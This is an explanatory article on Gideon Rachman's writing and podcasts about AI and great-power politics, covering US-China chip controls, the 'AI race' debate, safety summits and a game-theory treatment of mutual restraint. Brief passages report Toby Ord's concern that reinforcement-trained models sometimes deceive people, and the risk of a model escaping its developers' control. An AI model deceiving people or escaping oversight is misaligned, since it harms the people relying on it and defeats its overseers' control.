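# Gideon Rachman on Artificial Intelligence and World Politics

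## Who Gideon Rachman is and how he sees world politics

Gideon Rachman is a British journalist and, since July 2006, the chief foreign affairs commentator of the *Financial Times* (FT). He writes a column on international politics, mainly about American foreign policy, the European Union and Asia, and hosts a weekly interview podcast, *The Rachman Review*. He came to artificial intelligence (AI) as a foreign affairs writer, not a technology writer, and treats it as something over which the United States and China compete and as a danger that governments may or may not be able to control. Before he took up the subject, he had already set out much of his view of how great powers behave in two books, *Zero-Sum World* (2010) and *Easternisation* (2016).

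Rachman began his career at the BBC World Service in 1984. He reported from Washington for *The Sunday Correspondent*, a British newspaper, from 1988 to 1990, and then spent fifteen years at *The Economist*. According to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques profile *Gideon Rachman*, he was deputy American editor, South-east Asia correspondent, then Asia editor in Bangkok, and Britain editor from 1997 to 2000, before writing the Charlemagne column on European affairs from Brussels. In 2016, ten years after moving to the FT, he won the Orwell Prize for political journalism and the Commentator Award of the European Press Prize. The Orwell Foundation, in *Gideon Rachman*, lists five of the columns he submitted. Their titles concern Greece, Russia, Britain, Europe and American power, and none mentions technology.

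### *Zero-Sum World*

In *Zero-Sum World* (published in the United States as *Zero-Sum Future*), Rachman (2010) argued that the 2008 financial crisis was pushing the great powers towards zero-sum relations, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He divides the thirty years before the crash into two periods. The Age of Transformation ran from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy, to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. The Age of Optimism followed and lasted until the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. In his account, the major powers joined a single economic system over these thirty years and each expected to grow richer from it, so each had some reason to welcome the others' growth. He calls this a win-win world, and he calls the period after the crash the Age of Anxiety.

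Rachman argues that the banking crisis set great powers against each other through its effects on jobs and confidence. In an extract from the book, he recalls hearing Larry Summers, Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, tell the Davos meeting of January 2010 that one in five American male workers aged between 25 and 55 was out of work. In the 1960s the figure had been one in twenty. Summers strongly implied that Chinese trade policies were partly to blame. Open trade with another country becomes hard to defend once voters believe that country's growth has taken their jobs. Meanwhile, Chinese confidence was rising. Two weeks after Lehman fell, Pan Wei, a scholar at Beijing University, told Rachman that in twenty years the Chinese would look Americans "straight in the eye as equals". Rachman saw the economic quarrel affecting the climate talks and contributing to open suspicion between the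 two countries' armed forces.

Rachman argued that no country could solve climate change, nuclear proliferation or failing states alone. With the United States weakened, he expected large international negotiations to get bogged down without a dominant power to drive them. He did not expect inventions to solve these problems either. He thought five beliefs had sustained the West through the Age of Optimism: faith in democracy, in markets, in the transforming power of technology, in peace between democracies and in American military supremacy. By the time Obama took office, all five looked battered to him. Technology had solved neither climate change nor the problems of occupying a foreign country.

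Rachman sympathised with the order he thought was failing. He counted himself among the people who had spent thirty years arguing for free markets, globalisation and Western democratic values, and he advised readers to "Keep calm and carry on", a British wartime slogan. His history is mostly about leaders, ideas and markets. The former Foreign Office minister MacShane (2010) complained in an admiring review, *Zero-Sum World, By Gideon Rachman*, that Rachman passed over the trade unions that helped bring down authoritarian governments in Poland, South Africa, Brazil and South Korea.

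A more damaging criticism, made by a reviewer of *Zero-Sum Future* in the Yale Review of International Studies, is that Rachman never settled what the "zero-sum" in his title meant. He might have meant that states fight to divide a fixed stock of benefits, but the reviewer thought he was really using the word as a catch-all for growing rivalry and the difficulty of solving shared problems. The reviewer also could not tell whether relations between the United States and China were actually zero-sum or only felt that way to the two countries' leaders.

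The reviewer has a substantive point. In a strictly zero-sum contest, one side's gains equal the other's losses, so no agreement can leave both better off. When a climate negotiation fails, however, governments miss a gain they could have shared. All of them would do better if they all cut emissions, but each would rather the others bore the cost. Rachman seems to be writing more about perception, since he describes a logic in which "one country's gain looks like another's loss". On that reading, the danger lies largely in what leaders believe, because a government that believes it is in a zero-sum contest will act accordingly even if it is wrong.

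*Zero-Sum World* has held up well as a forecast of relations between Washington and Beijing. In a foreword added in 2011, Rachman cited a Chinese stealth fighter that first flew while the US defence secretary was visiting Beijing, and quarrels over the South China Sea. President Hu Jintao had just warned against "zero-sum cold war thinking". The rivalry has since continued through changes of party in the White House. In an August 2023 column, Rachman wrote that Joe Biden's team had come to share many of Donald Trump's basic assumptions about trade, globalisation and China.

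The zero-sum idea is now applied to AI. The term "AI race" implies that the United States and China are competing to be first to a decisive lead in the technology, and in July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, described this as treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and rejected the premise that either country could achieve true dominance. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that a sense that technology competition is becoming zero-sum pervades Washington and Beijing, but that nobody in either capital has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The distinction the Yale reviewer drew fifteen years earlier between belief and fact applies here too, since the belief that the competition is zero-sum is well documented but whether it is true is still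 disputed.

Views differ on whether the United States and China will cooperate on AI. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign that the two governments would agree on arms control for AI. The Asia Research Institute, in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, was more hopeful, arguing that neither government wants a catastrophe and that both appeared to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors.

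Rachman's record is more mixed outside the American-Chinese relationship. He thought the debt crisis had put the euro's future in doubt, but the currency survived and more countries have adopted it. He saw zero-sum logic blocking a climate agreement, but governments reached one in Paris in 2015, with Washington and Beijing both pushing for it, although the United States has since withdrawn twice. The crash may not be needed to explain some of what he got right. *Book Review* (2011), in the International Affairs Review, leaves open whether the world had entered a new zero-sum era or was "simply repeating history". Rachman partly concedes this when he calls friction between established and rising powers the traditional stuff of international relations.

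### *Easternisation*

The rise of Asia was one of several causes of tension in the earlier book, but it became the main subject of *Easternisation* (2016). ArtReview summarised the book's premise as a chain: two thirds of the world's people would live in Asia by 2025, large populations drive economic growth, and economic weight turns into military power. If China overtakes the United States, the two may fall into what political scientists call the Thucydides trap, the tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up fighting. The term is named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

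Rachman did not expect the shift to be smooth. *The East Wind Is Coming*, by the Indian foreign policy analyst C. Raja Mohan (2016), gives the fullest account of his reasoning. Mohan reports that Rachman told Western readers who hoped China or India would stumble that a crisis in Asia would not restore the old order, since the West's own rise had included the American civil war and two world wars. He told Asian readers that their continent was deeply divided, both within China and India and between China and its neighbours. He also thought that the West's institutions, meaning the dollar and the commercial and political law on which other countries rely, would remain its one great advantage after its share of the world's wealth had shrunk. But he warned that if Americans and Europeans used those institutions too overtly for political ends, the rest of the world would find them less attractive.

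Rachman observed that most Asian governments did not want Chinese hegemony and were glad of an American military presence. His main recommendation was therefore a resolute American stance in the Pacific, which might buy time for changes inside China that would make its power less threatening to its neighbours. Mohan, who liked the book, says only "Perhaps" to that hope.

Oliver Stuenkel, a scholar of international relations in Brazil, was harsher. In *Easternisation* (Stuenkel, 2016), he argued that Rachman's conclusion contradicts the chapters before it. Rachman tells readers that China's rise is inevitable and resistance largely pointless, then "suddenly changes course" and advises the United States to push back until Beijing accepts democratisation. Stuenkel thought democratisation unlikely, and said it would not solve the problem, because even a democratic China would hardly accept American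 hegemony in the long run.

Rachman has a partial answer to the charge of contradiction. A country that cannot stop another's economy from growing may still be able to stop that country from dominating the western Pacific, especially with allies who want the same thing. The second half of Stuenkel's objection is harder to answer. If the rivalry comes from China's size and position, a change of regime would not end it, and it is unclear what the United States would use the extra time for. The same question applies to export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad or giving foreigners access to them. In AI, these controls apply mainly to advanced chips.

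Reviewers disagreed about the subject of *Easternisation*. Stuenkel thought that much of it dealt with China and the American response, and that "Asia" in the title was a misnomer. Prospect praised it as a book about the world order, in which Beijing barely figures in three of the best chapters.

Writers on the shift of power to the east have mostly predicted it too early. In his 2011 foreword Rachman cited a projection by *The Economist* that China might have the world's largest economy by 2019. At market exchange rates the United States was still comfortably ahead that year, though China had already passed it after adjusting for local prices. Asia's share of the world's population in 2025 was nearer three fifths than two thirds. Political events have fitted Rachman's view more closely. In late 2026 Xi Jinping received Trump and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen. An episode of *The Rachman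 Review* about the meeting had "the dawn of a post-western world" in its title, but its summary included the question of whether the meeting had any real substance.

AI is an awkward case for the thesis. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the United States had developed the most notable AI models as of 2024, had ten times as many data centres as China and spent nearly four times as much on AI servers. American technology companies invested $300 billion in AI infrastructure that year, six times the Chinese figure. These figures do not show the technology moving east. CISAC's *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* also puts the United States ahead, but describes its lead as fragile.

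INSEAD Knowledge adds, however, that the outcome will also depend on how widely each country can spread the technology, where a lead in investment matters less. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A country whose open-weight models become the default in Jakarta or Nairobi gains influence there even if its best system trails the best American one. Investment figures would not measure that kind of easternisation.

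### Rachman's views and his guests' views

Rachman discusses AI in his columns and on his podcast. The columns are better evidence of what he thinks, because in them he argues in his own name. On the podcast he mostly asks the questions, so his choice of guests and subjects reveals what worries him, but the answers give the guests' views.

An episode from September 2020 shows how easily a guest's views can be mistaken for Rachman's. The published summary of Rachman (2020), in *Putting existential risk on the agenda*, opens by naming man-made pathogens and "thinking machines" as the biggest threats to human existence, ahead of nuclear war and climate change. That ranking comes from the guest, the Australian philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* had come out that year. The Future of Life Institute, in *The Precipice* (2020), called the book a "new cornerstone text" in the field of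 existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The episode does show that Rachman thought the subject worth half an hour of a foreign affairs programme two years before ChatGPT appeared. He returned to it with the legal scholar Anu Bradford for Rachman (2023), in *How much should we fear artificial intelligence?*, and in 2026 he interviewed the writer Sebastian Mallaby for Rachman, in *The backlash against AI*, and then Ord a second time.

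The FT keeps transcripts of these conversations on its website. The freely available show notes give the guest, the topic and perhaps a question or two, so readers can't tell from them whether Rachman agreed with Ord or pressed him. The notes also include reading lists, and the one for the Mallaby episode has the headlines "AI companies are just companies" and "Pope's appeal can't change the AI race's risky logic". Both are listed without a byline, so neither can be taken as Rachman's opinion.

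His columns raise a similar difficulty, because most of them are behind the newspaper's paywall and appear elsewhere as a headline and a one-line summary. *Gideon Rachman*, from China-US Focus, lists several from 2018 and 2019 in this form. The summary for 20 November 2018 reads "Growing military tensions make the US-China trade dispute harder to settle", which is recognisably the argument of *Zero-Sum World*. But editors usually write such lines, which leave out the column's reasoning.

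There is no such doubt about his books, including the two later ones, *The Age of the Strongman* (2022) and *War Is Interested in You* (2026). For an episode about the latter, the FT's foreign editor, Alec Russell, took over as presenter and interviewed Rachman.

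## The contest between the United States and China over AI

AI first appeared in Rachman's columns as an item in a trade dispute. By September 2018 Donald Trump had put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese exports and was preparing to tax another $200 billion. In *America, China and the route to all-out trade war*, Rachman (2018) argued that neither government would find it easy to back down, partly because of technology. Washington wanted China to buy more American goods, but it also objected to Beijing's use of industrial policy to build national champions in the industries of the future, among which he named self-driving vehicles and AI. To meet that complaint, China would have had to change the relationship between its state and its companies. He wrote that the demand looked to Beijing like an attempt to keep China out of the most profitable and strategically important industries, and that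 no Chinese government was likely to accept it.

Rachman thought the quarrel with China differed from Trump's quarrels with Mexico, Canada and the European Union because it had a strategic side. The Europeans could promise to buy more soyabeans. The United States and China had much less to bargain over, because each government thought the industry in dispute would help decide which country leads the world.

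### From Huawei to Taiwan's chips

In *The US, China and the return of a two-bloc world*, a column from around March 2019, Rachman predicted that technology could split the world as military alliances had in the cold war. China led no military alliance because it offered no other country a security guarantee. But the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sold 5G mobile networks, which American officials were urging their allies to refuse, and no American firm sold an alternative. China had long banned Google and Facebook. Rachman thought that as governments worried more about who controlled their citizens' data, countries might have to choose between an American "tech-universe" and a Chinese one. He expected the split would then spread, because almost all business and military activity depends on data and communications.

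Countries were already facing consequences for their choices. When Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at Washington's request, China arrested Canadian citizens within days. Britain risked its intelligence-sharing with the United States if it let Huawei in, but excluding the company could damage its hopes of more trade with China.

The prediction was fairly accurate for mobile networks. By October 2020, Rachman was reporting that American pressure was working in Britain and, to an extent, in Germany. The prediction fits AI less well. Most Chinese models run on chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, so a ministry in a third country can run a Chinese open-weight model on American hardware and belong to both universes. Rhodium Group also counts middle powers and the big technology companies as contestants, so the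 contest has more than two sides. Still, Asia Society expects Chinese companies eventually to sell chips and models abroad as a package, which would be much closer to the world Rachman described.

In *A new cold war*, an essay of October 2020, Rachman (2020) compared the rivalry with the cold war at length and called China a plausible rival in a "tech race". He judged some Chinese companies vulnerable if the United States cut off their chips, but thought the country was ahead in mobile payments and a formidable competitor in AI and medicine. The rivalry reminded him of the space race. Yet he pointed out that neither battle nor space had settled the cold war. The Soviet system collapsed under its own internal problems, and he suggested that the health of each country's domestic system might decide the new contest too. That precedent is a reason to doubt that a single technology will settle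 the matter, since the Soviet Union lasted another twenty-two years after the United States won the race to the moon in 1969.

In April 2023, after the Chinese navy had encircled Taiwan in an exercise, Rachman (2023) backed Joe Biden's promise to defend the island in *Why Biden's pledge to defend Taiwan makes sense*. Biden had by then made the promise four times. Rachman based his case on political freedom in the Chinese-speaking world, the balance of power in Asia, and the world economy. His economic argument included Taiwan's role in chipmaking. In the version published by the NZ Herald, he wrote that Taiwan made more than 60% of all semiconductors and about 90% of the most advanced. He argued that an invasion might destroy the factories, and that if they survived and China controlled them, Beijing would have a "chokehold" on the world economy.

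His examples were phones, cars and industrial machinery. The argument is stronger for AI, because developers train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on the kind of advanced chip that is hardest to make outside Taiwan. In an October 2026 essay, Niall Ferguson, the internet researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, still saw Taiwan's chips as a possible cause of war. A Chinese digest of the essay, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), lists the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as irreplaceable for now.

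Rachman's column of 7 August 2023, reproduced in Today in the Markets' *Why Joe Biden is the heir to Trump*, discussed how much Biden's team had taken over from Trump. Rachman wrote that Trump probably saw tariffs as a way to get a better trade deal, and that Trump would abuse China and praise Xi Jinping almost in the same breath. Biden's team cared less about the trade balance and was restricting exports of key technologies more systematically. Rachman thought these were mostly differences of implementation. Both administrations believed that forty years of American policy towards China had failed.

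Practical Stock Investing (2023), a blog whose author admires Rachman, complained that he left out Trump's desire to disband NATO. The omission matters for technology policy because the campaign against Huawei depended on persuading allies, which is harder for a president who threatens them.

In "The battle for AI supremacy", an episode of *The Rachman Review* released on 13 November 2025, Rachman interviewed John Thornhill of the FT and Caiwei Chen of *MIT Technology Review*, who had also written a joint article, "The State of AI: is China about to win the race?". In their assessments, Thornhill and Chen weighed American strength in research and chips against China's cheaper, open models. The words "supremacy" and "race" in the two titles imply that somebody can win, which many people who study the competition doubt.

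### Is there a race to win?

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates several disagreements. One is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning a system that surpasses human beings in every field, or improve more slowly and unevenly. Another is whether rivals can quickly imitate a breakthrough or will find catching up increasingly slow and expensive. A third is whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier. The race can be decisive only if superintelligence is within reach and imitation is slow.

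The argument for a decisive race begins with scaling laws, the observation that models improve at a predictable rate as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories believe these laws will continue to hold. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they do, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics, though he adds that other researchers are more sceptical. A system able to do AI research could then help build its successor. The first country to have such a system would improve its AI faster than its rival, and a lead of a few months might become impossible to close.

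Members of the Biden administration came to think along these lines after the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is hostile to the idea. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the key chips. They could then offer authoritarian governments a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies. His proposal is close to Rachman's advice in *Easternisation*, and Stuenkel's doubt about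 a democratic China applies to it too.

People who hold this view do not need to be certain of it. If they are wrong, the United States will have spent a great deal of money on data centres and lost some trade, but if they are right and it holds back, the loss may be permanent. How persuasive that argument is depends on what one thinks China would do with a lead. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* gives roughly this answer, that AI is a race if the two countries are in an existential struggle.

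Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that AI can bring lasting power even without superintelligence. In Huxiu's summary, they call AI an imperial technology. A few American and Chinese companies have the energy, minerals, chips and capital that frontier AI requires, and every country that uses their models and hardware comes to depend on them, even without alliances or threats of force. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has ample power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. They also warn that a great power can rarely afford technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare all at once. In 2024, American interest payments of about $881 billion already exceeded the defence budget. A country could therefore lead in AI and still decline under the cost. Rachman made a similar point in 2020 when he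 suggested that domestic weakness might settle the contest.

The opposing case starts from what China is doing. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to get AI into industry, chiefly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state programme to build AGI at scale would require.

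Mallaby, a guest on Rachman's podcast, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the contest may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If Beijing treats AI as something like electricity, he argues, the country that uses it best gains most, and having the best model in a given month matters less.

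Critics also ask who gains from talk of a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition in 2018 while testifying about Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. The Financial Times has published a similar criticism. The summary of its *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025), which appears without a byline and so cannot be attributed to Rachman, calls the idea of a final battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying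 tool for Silicon Valley".

The lobbying is a weaker reason for doubt than China's published plans and modest spending. A company can profit from a warning that is true, and the people who designed Biden's chip controls included researchers with a long-standing interest in existential risk. But a government would not announce a secret programme, and a shortage of chips would hold down China's spending whatever Beijing wanted. Opinion may also be changing. Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen specialists that September for *How China Thinks About AI*, wrote that several experts had "for a long time" insisted that China was not pursuing AGI. One White House adviser's claim that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI looks weaker now, given how fast models have improved since.

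The United States and China may still be rivals in AI even if their contest has no finish line. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues that Beijing should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI while the competition is at an early stage. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Both men want foreign users, and a country that builds its public services on one supplier's system will find it expensive to switch.

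Rachman's columns from 2018 to 2023 describe a contest of this kind, over whose networks other countries would install and who would control the factories that make their chips. He used the phrase "tech race" in 2020, but he did not claim that the first country to reach some level of AI would win lasting dominance, and his history of the cold war is evidence against that claim. The public record does not show whether he has since come to believe in a decisive AI race.

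### Chips, copying and the size of the lead

The two views lead to different policies on chips. A government that expects a decisive race will want to keep advanced chips from its rival. In October 2022 the Biden administration put broad controls on selling China these chips and the equipment to make them. A government that cares more about worldwide adoption has a reason to sell. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed.

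In 2025 Trump reversed course and eased the limits on sales. Security experts and former officials from his first administration called this "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, quoted in Phenomenal World (2025). As recently as that March, when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy, no big technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware. The reversal made Rachman's claim that the two parties had come to share a China policy look weaker for a time, but it seemed to support his remark about Trump's caprice.

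Asia Society makes the best practical case against the controls, which is that refusing to sell to China gives its chipmakers a captive market and pushes them to improve faster. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun adapting their models to Chinese chips and have trained some models on them. Much of the dispute over chips is about timing, because the chipmakers will take years to improve and the objection has little force for someone who thinks the next two or three years will decide everything.

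By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Such a short lead after four years of export controls suggests that rivals can follow quickly. It is still consistent with the race argument, which predicts that a lead will begin to widen only once AI speeds up its own development.

American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. If distillation explains much of how China has stayed so close, American developers start to lose their lead as soon as they release a model to the public. Chinese developers would also be relying partly on American work, and a company that copies a model this way has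 trouble surpassing it. American laboratories could widen the gap by keeping their best systems to themselves, but they would then lose foreign customers to open Chinese models, which is the outcome Sacks feared.

In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to remote access. Until then a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country and train a model on Nvidia chips that never entered China. Because Chinese developers used such data centres, the gap in late 2026 is a poor measure of what strict controls can do. The new rule also moved Trump back towards the policy of denial that Rachman had described in 2023. The case for controls will be stronger if the gap widens during 2027, but Asia Society's warning will have been right if Chinese developers keep pace on their own chips.

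## Whether AI is a danger to humanity and whether governments can regulate it

Since ChatGPT appeared, Rachman has devoted three episodes of *The Rachman Review* to the dangers of AI. The freely available record seems to contain no column by him on AI safety, regulation, or the summits governments held at Bletchley Park, Paris and Delhi.

### Three interviews

In mid-2023 Rachman asked Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, how much people should fear AI. Scientists had been warning of catastrophe, and AI executives had just compared the threat to pandemics and nuclear war. They also discussed the American, European and Chinese approaches to regulation. The show notes don't include Bradford's answers, but her book *Digital Empires*, published that September, discusses the same three approaches. In her account, the United States leaves most decisions about technology to companies,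 China uses technology to strengthen the state, and the European Union starts from citizens' rights. Bradford also coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how global companies may follow the EU's strict rules everywhere, because making one product is often cheaper than making several. If she is right, Europe can influence how AI develops even though it does not lead in the technology.

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with a major diplomatic breakthrough, though he conceded that they had not come close to solving every policy problem. The agreement soon weakened. France called its February 2025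 summit the AI Action Summit, and Vice-President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. India's summit a year later, the AI Impact Summit, also left "safety" out of its title.

On 28 May 2026 Rachman interviewed Sebastian Mallaby, who had written a book about Demis Hassabis and his company, Google DeepMind. They discussed the growing backlash against AI, and Rachman asked why people were worried and what governments could do to reduce the risks. Mallaby answered similar questions elsewhere that year. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he called for regulation as soon as possible and expected Europe to have to follow the American lead, close to the reverse of the Brussels effect. After a visit to China he argued in the *New York Times* that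 American controls on chip exports had failed. According to The Wire China, he wanted the two countries to agree on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow had on nuclear weapons.

Toby Ord's second appearance, in an episode called "Could AI really end humanity?", came out around 1 October 2026. Rachman asked whether governments could regulate the technology effectively or whether it was too late. The episode notes mention high-profile safety incidents and warnings from the industry. Their reading list includes a report that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

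In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered. He has since become more worried about how developers train the models. According to the summary of a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he thought the risk had gone from speculative to serious. Early language models had no goals of their own. Developers then began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and the resulting systems pursue goals and sometimes deceive people while doing so. Ord also worries that somebody will use AI to design a biological weapon.

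In 2023 Rachman's guest compared three systems of regulation as if governments still had time to choose between them. By autumn 2026 Rachman was asking whether any system could work.

### The case for an agreement like nuclear arms control

Other writers on world politics have also become alarmed. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian of Europe Garton Ash (2026) reported from Silicon Valley that specialists there expected AI to start training its own successors within a couple of years. He noted that Elon Musk puts the chance of killer robots murdering everyone at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has the intuition that "we're toast". Nobody has a reliable method for making these guesses, but a government can act without a precise figure, since even a chance of a few per cent would be far higher than the risks it accepts from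 nuclear power stations or aircraft.

The argument for a treaty also depends on how easily the damage would cross borders. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) gives two examples. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model threatened cyber security, and an attacker who could disable the computer systems on which everything else depends would have unlimited scope for extortion. Someone might also use AI to design a lethal pathogen. A testing law in the United States or China would not protect people there from a pathogen designed with the other country's model. The Financial Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution*, which should not be attributed to Rachman, concludes that national rules are not enough. It proposes a global agreement, ideally centred on China and the United States, on how developers test and control AI and who pays for the damage. The Asia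 Research Institute would accept a lighter arrangement in which governments agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together.

Supporters of an agreement on AI can point out that Washington and Moscow agreed to limit nuclear weapons without trusting each other. The two governments came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. The next year they set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. Each side could use its own satellites to check much of the other's compliance with the 1972 agreement. The world's stock of warheads nevertheless kept growing until the mid-1980s.

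Mallaby drew a more surprising lesson from the same history in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, suggesting that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising. He reasoned that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly, and that using them became too dangerous once others had them. This argument works best for deliberate attacks. The threat of retaliation can deter a government but not a model that has escaped its developers' control, and a second country with powerful AI means more places where a model might escape. In the Trumponomics podcast episode *Why the US Must Engage China on AI Safety*, Mallaby also treated China's progress as a reason for Washington to start talking to Beijing.

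Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* explains why an AI treaty would be harder to write than a nuclear one. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads because they have detectable signatures. They cannot count algorithms in the same way, and may not discover everything a model can do even when they have access to it. Nuclear power is also fairly easy to tell apart from nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of policing the distinction. But the same AI model may both speed up medical research and help someone build a weapon, so a treaty that banned dangerous uses might also have to restrict profitable ones.

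### What one country can do alone

Governments can regulate AI without waiting for a treaty. Every company that makes frontier models has offices, staff and data centres in some country, and that country can require it to test its models, admit outside inspectors and report accidents. Because the best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, the United States could delay each new release a little and still be ahead. Much of the danger to Americans comes from American models, which the US government can make safer without any other government's agreement.

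A government may also find safety rules worth having whatever its rival does. A country that stops its developers from releasing a model that can break into banks protects its own banks. China already regulates its AI companies for its own reasons. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to keep politically unacceptable content out of their services. Such rules fall far short of preventing extinction, but they show that the state can make developers change their products. If Bradford is right about the Brussels effect, strict rules in a large market will also affect people outside it.

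National rules do little about a dangerous model developed abroad, particularly an open-weight one, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Strict rules can also put a country at a disadvantage. A two-week test is a small burden on a developer, but a year-long halt might lose the country its lead, so a government is likely to be more willing to order the test. The usefulness of national rules therefore depends on how much restraint the danger requires. People who think better testing would be enough can be fairly optimistic about them, but anyone who shares Hinton's intuition will want the kind of halt that no country is likely to adopt alone.

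### Why each side might race anyway

Sceptics think that rivalry will defeat both approaches. Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by financial and physical constraints. Officials in Washington talk about the second race in absolute terms. According to the magazine article *MAD problem*, the US treasury secretary told the *Wall Street Journal*, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". A government that believes this will not slow down even if a rival promises to.

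The argument holds even if neither government is reckless. Suppose each can either restrain its developers or accelerate, and both most prefer mutual restraint. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how much each government values an outcome, with the American score first.

| | China restrains | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States accelerates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

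If Washington is sure that Beijing will hold back, it does best to hold back too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If it is sure that Beijing will accelerate, it does best to accelerate, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. The same is true for Beijing. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

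The outcome depends on what each side expects. Let p be Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and acceleration is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than two thirds. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back will therefore accelerate, even though it would prefer that neither did. Rachman pointed to a similar danger in *Zero-Sum World*.

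Cooperation is harder if a country can win lasting dominance by racing alone, as believers in a decisive AI race expect. If the score for accelerating alone rises from 3 to 5, accelerating becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side can rely on a promise of restraint without some way to enforce it. But if a lone racer would probably lose control of its own system, the score should be lower than 3. How the two governments judge the danger therefore affects whether they can cooperate against it.

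Verification would be worth having even if inspectors missed half the cheating. Suppose they have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume work without falling behind. When they do, both countries return to the race and score 2. In the stag hunt, the expected score of a country that restrains itself while its rival cheats rises from 0 to 1, and the cheat's falls from 3 to 2.5. Washington then needs only a 40 per cent chance of Chinese restraint, rather than 67 per cent, to hold back itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat's expected score falls from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping its word, so mutual restraint becomes stable where it was impossible before.

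Inspectors would probably look at hardware first, since algorithms are hard to count. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so satellites can find the largest data centres and inspectors could count the chips inside. It is harder to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, which would make any limit based on chips less effective each year. Inspectors would also have little time to detect cheating. A missile silo takes months or years to build and one extra silo hardly matters, but if AI begins to speed up its own development, a few months of undetected cheating could matter.

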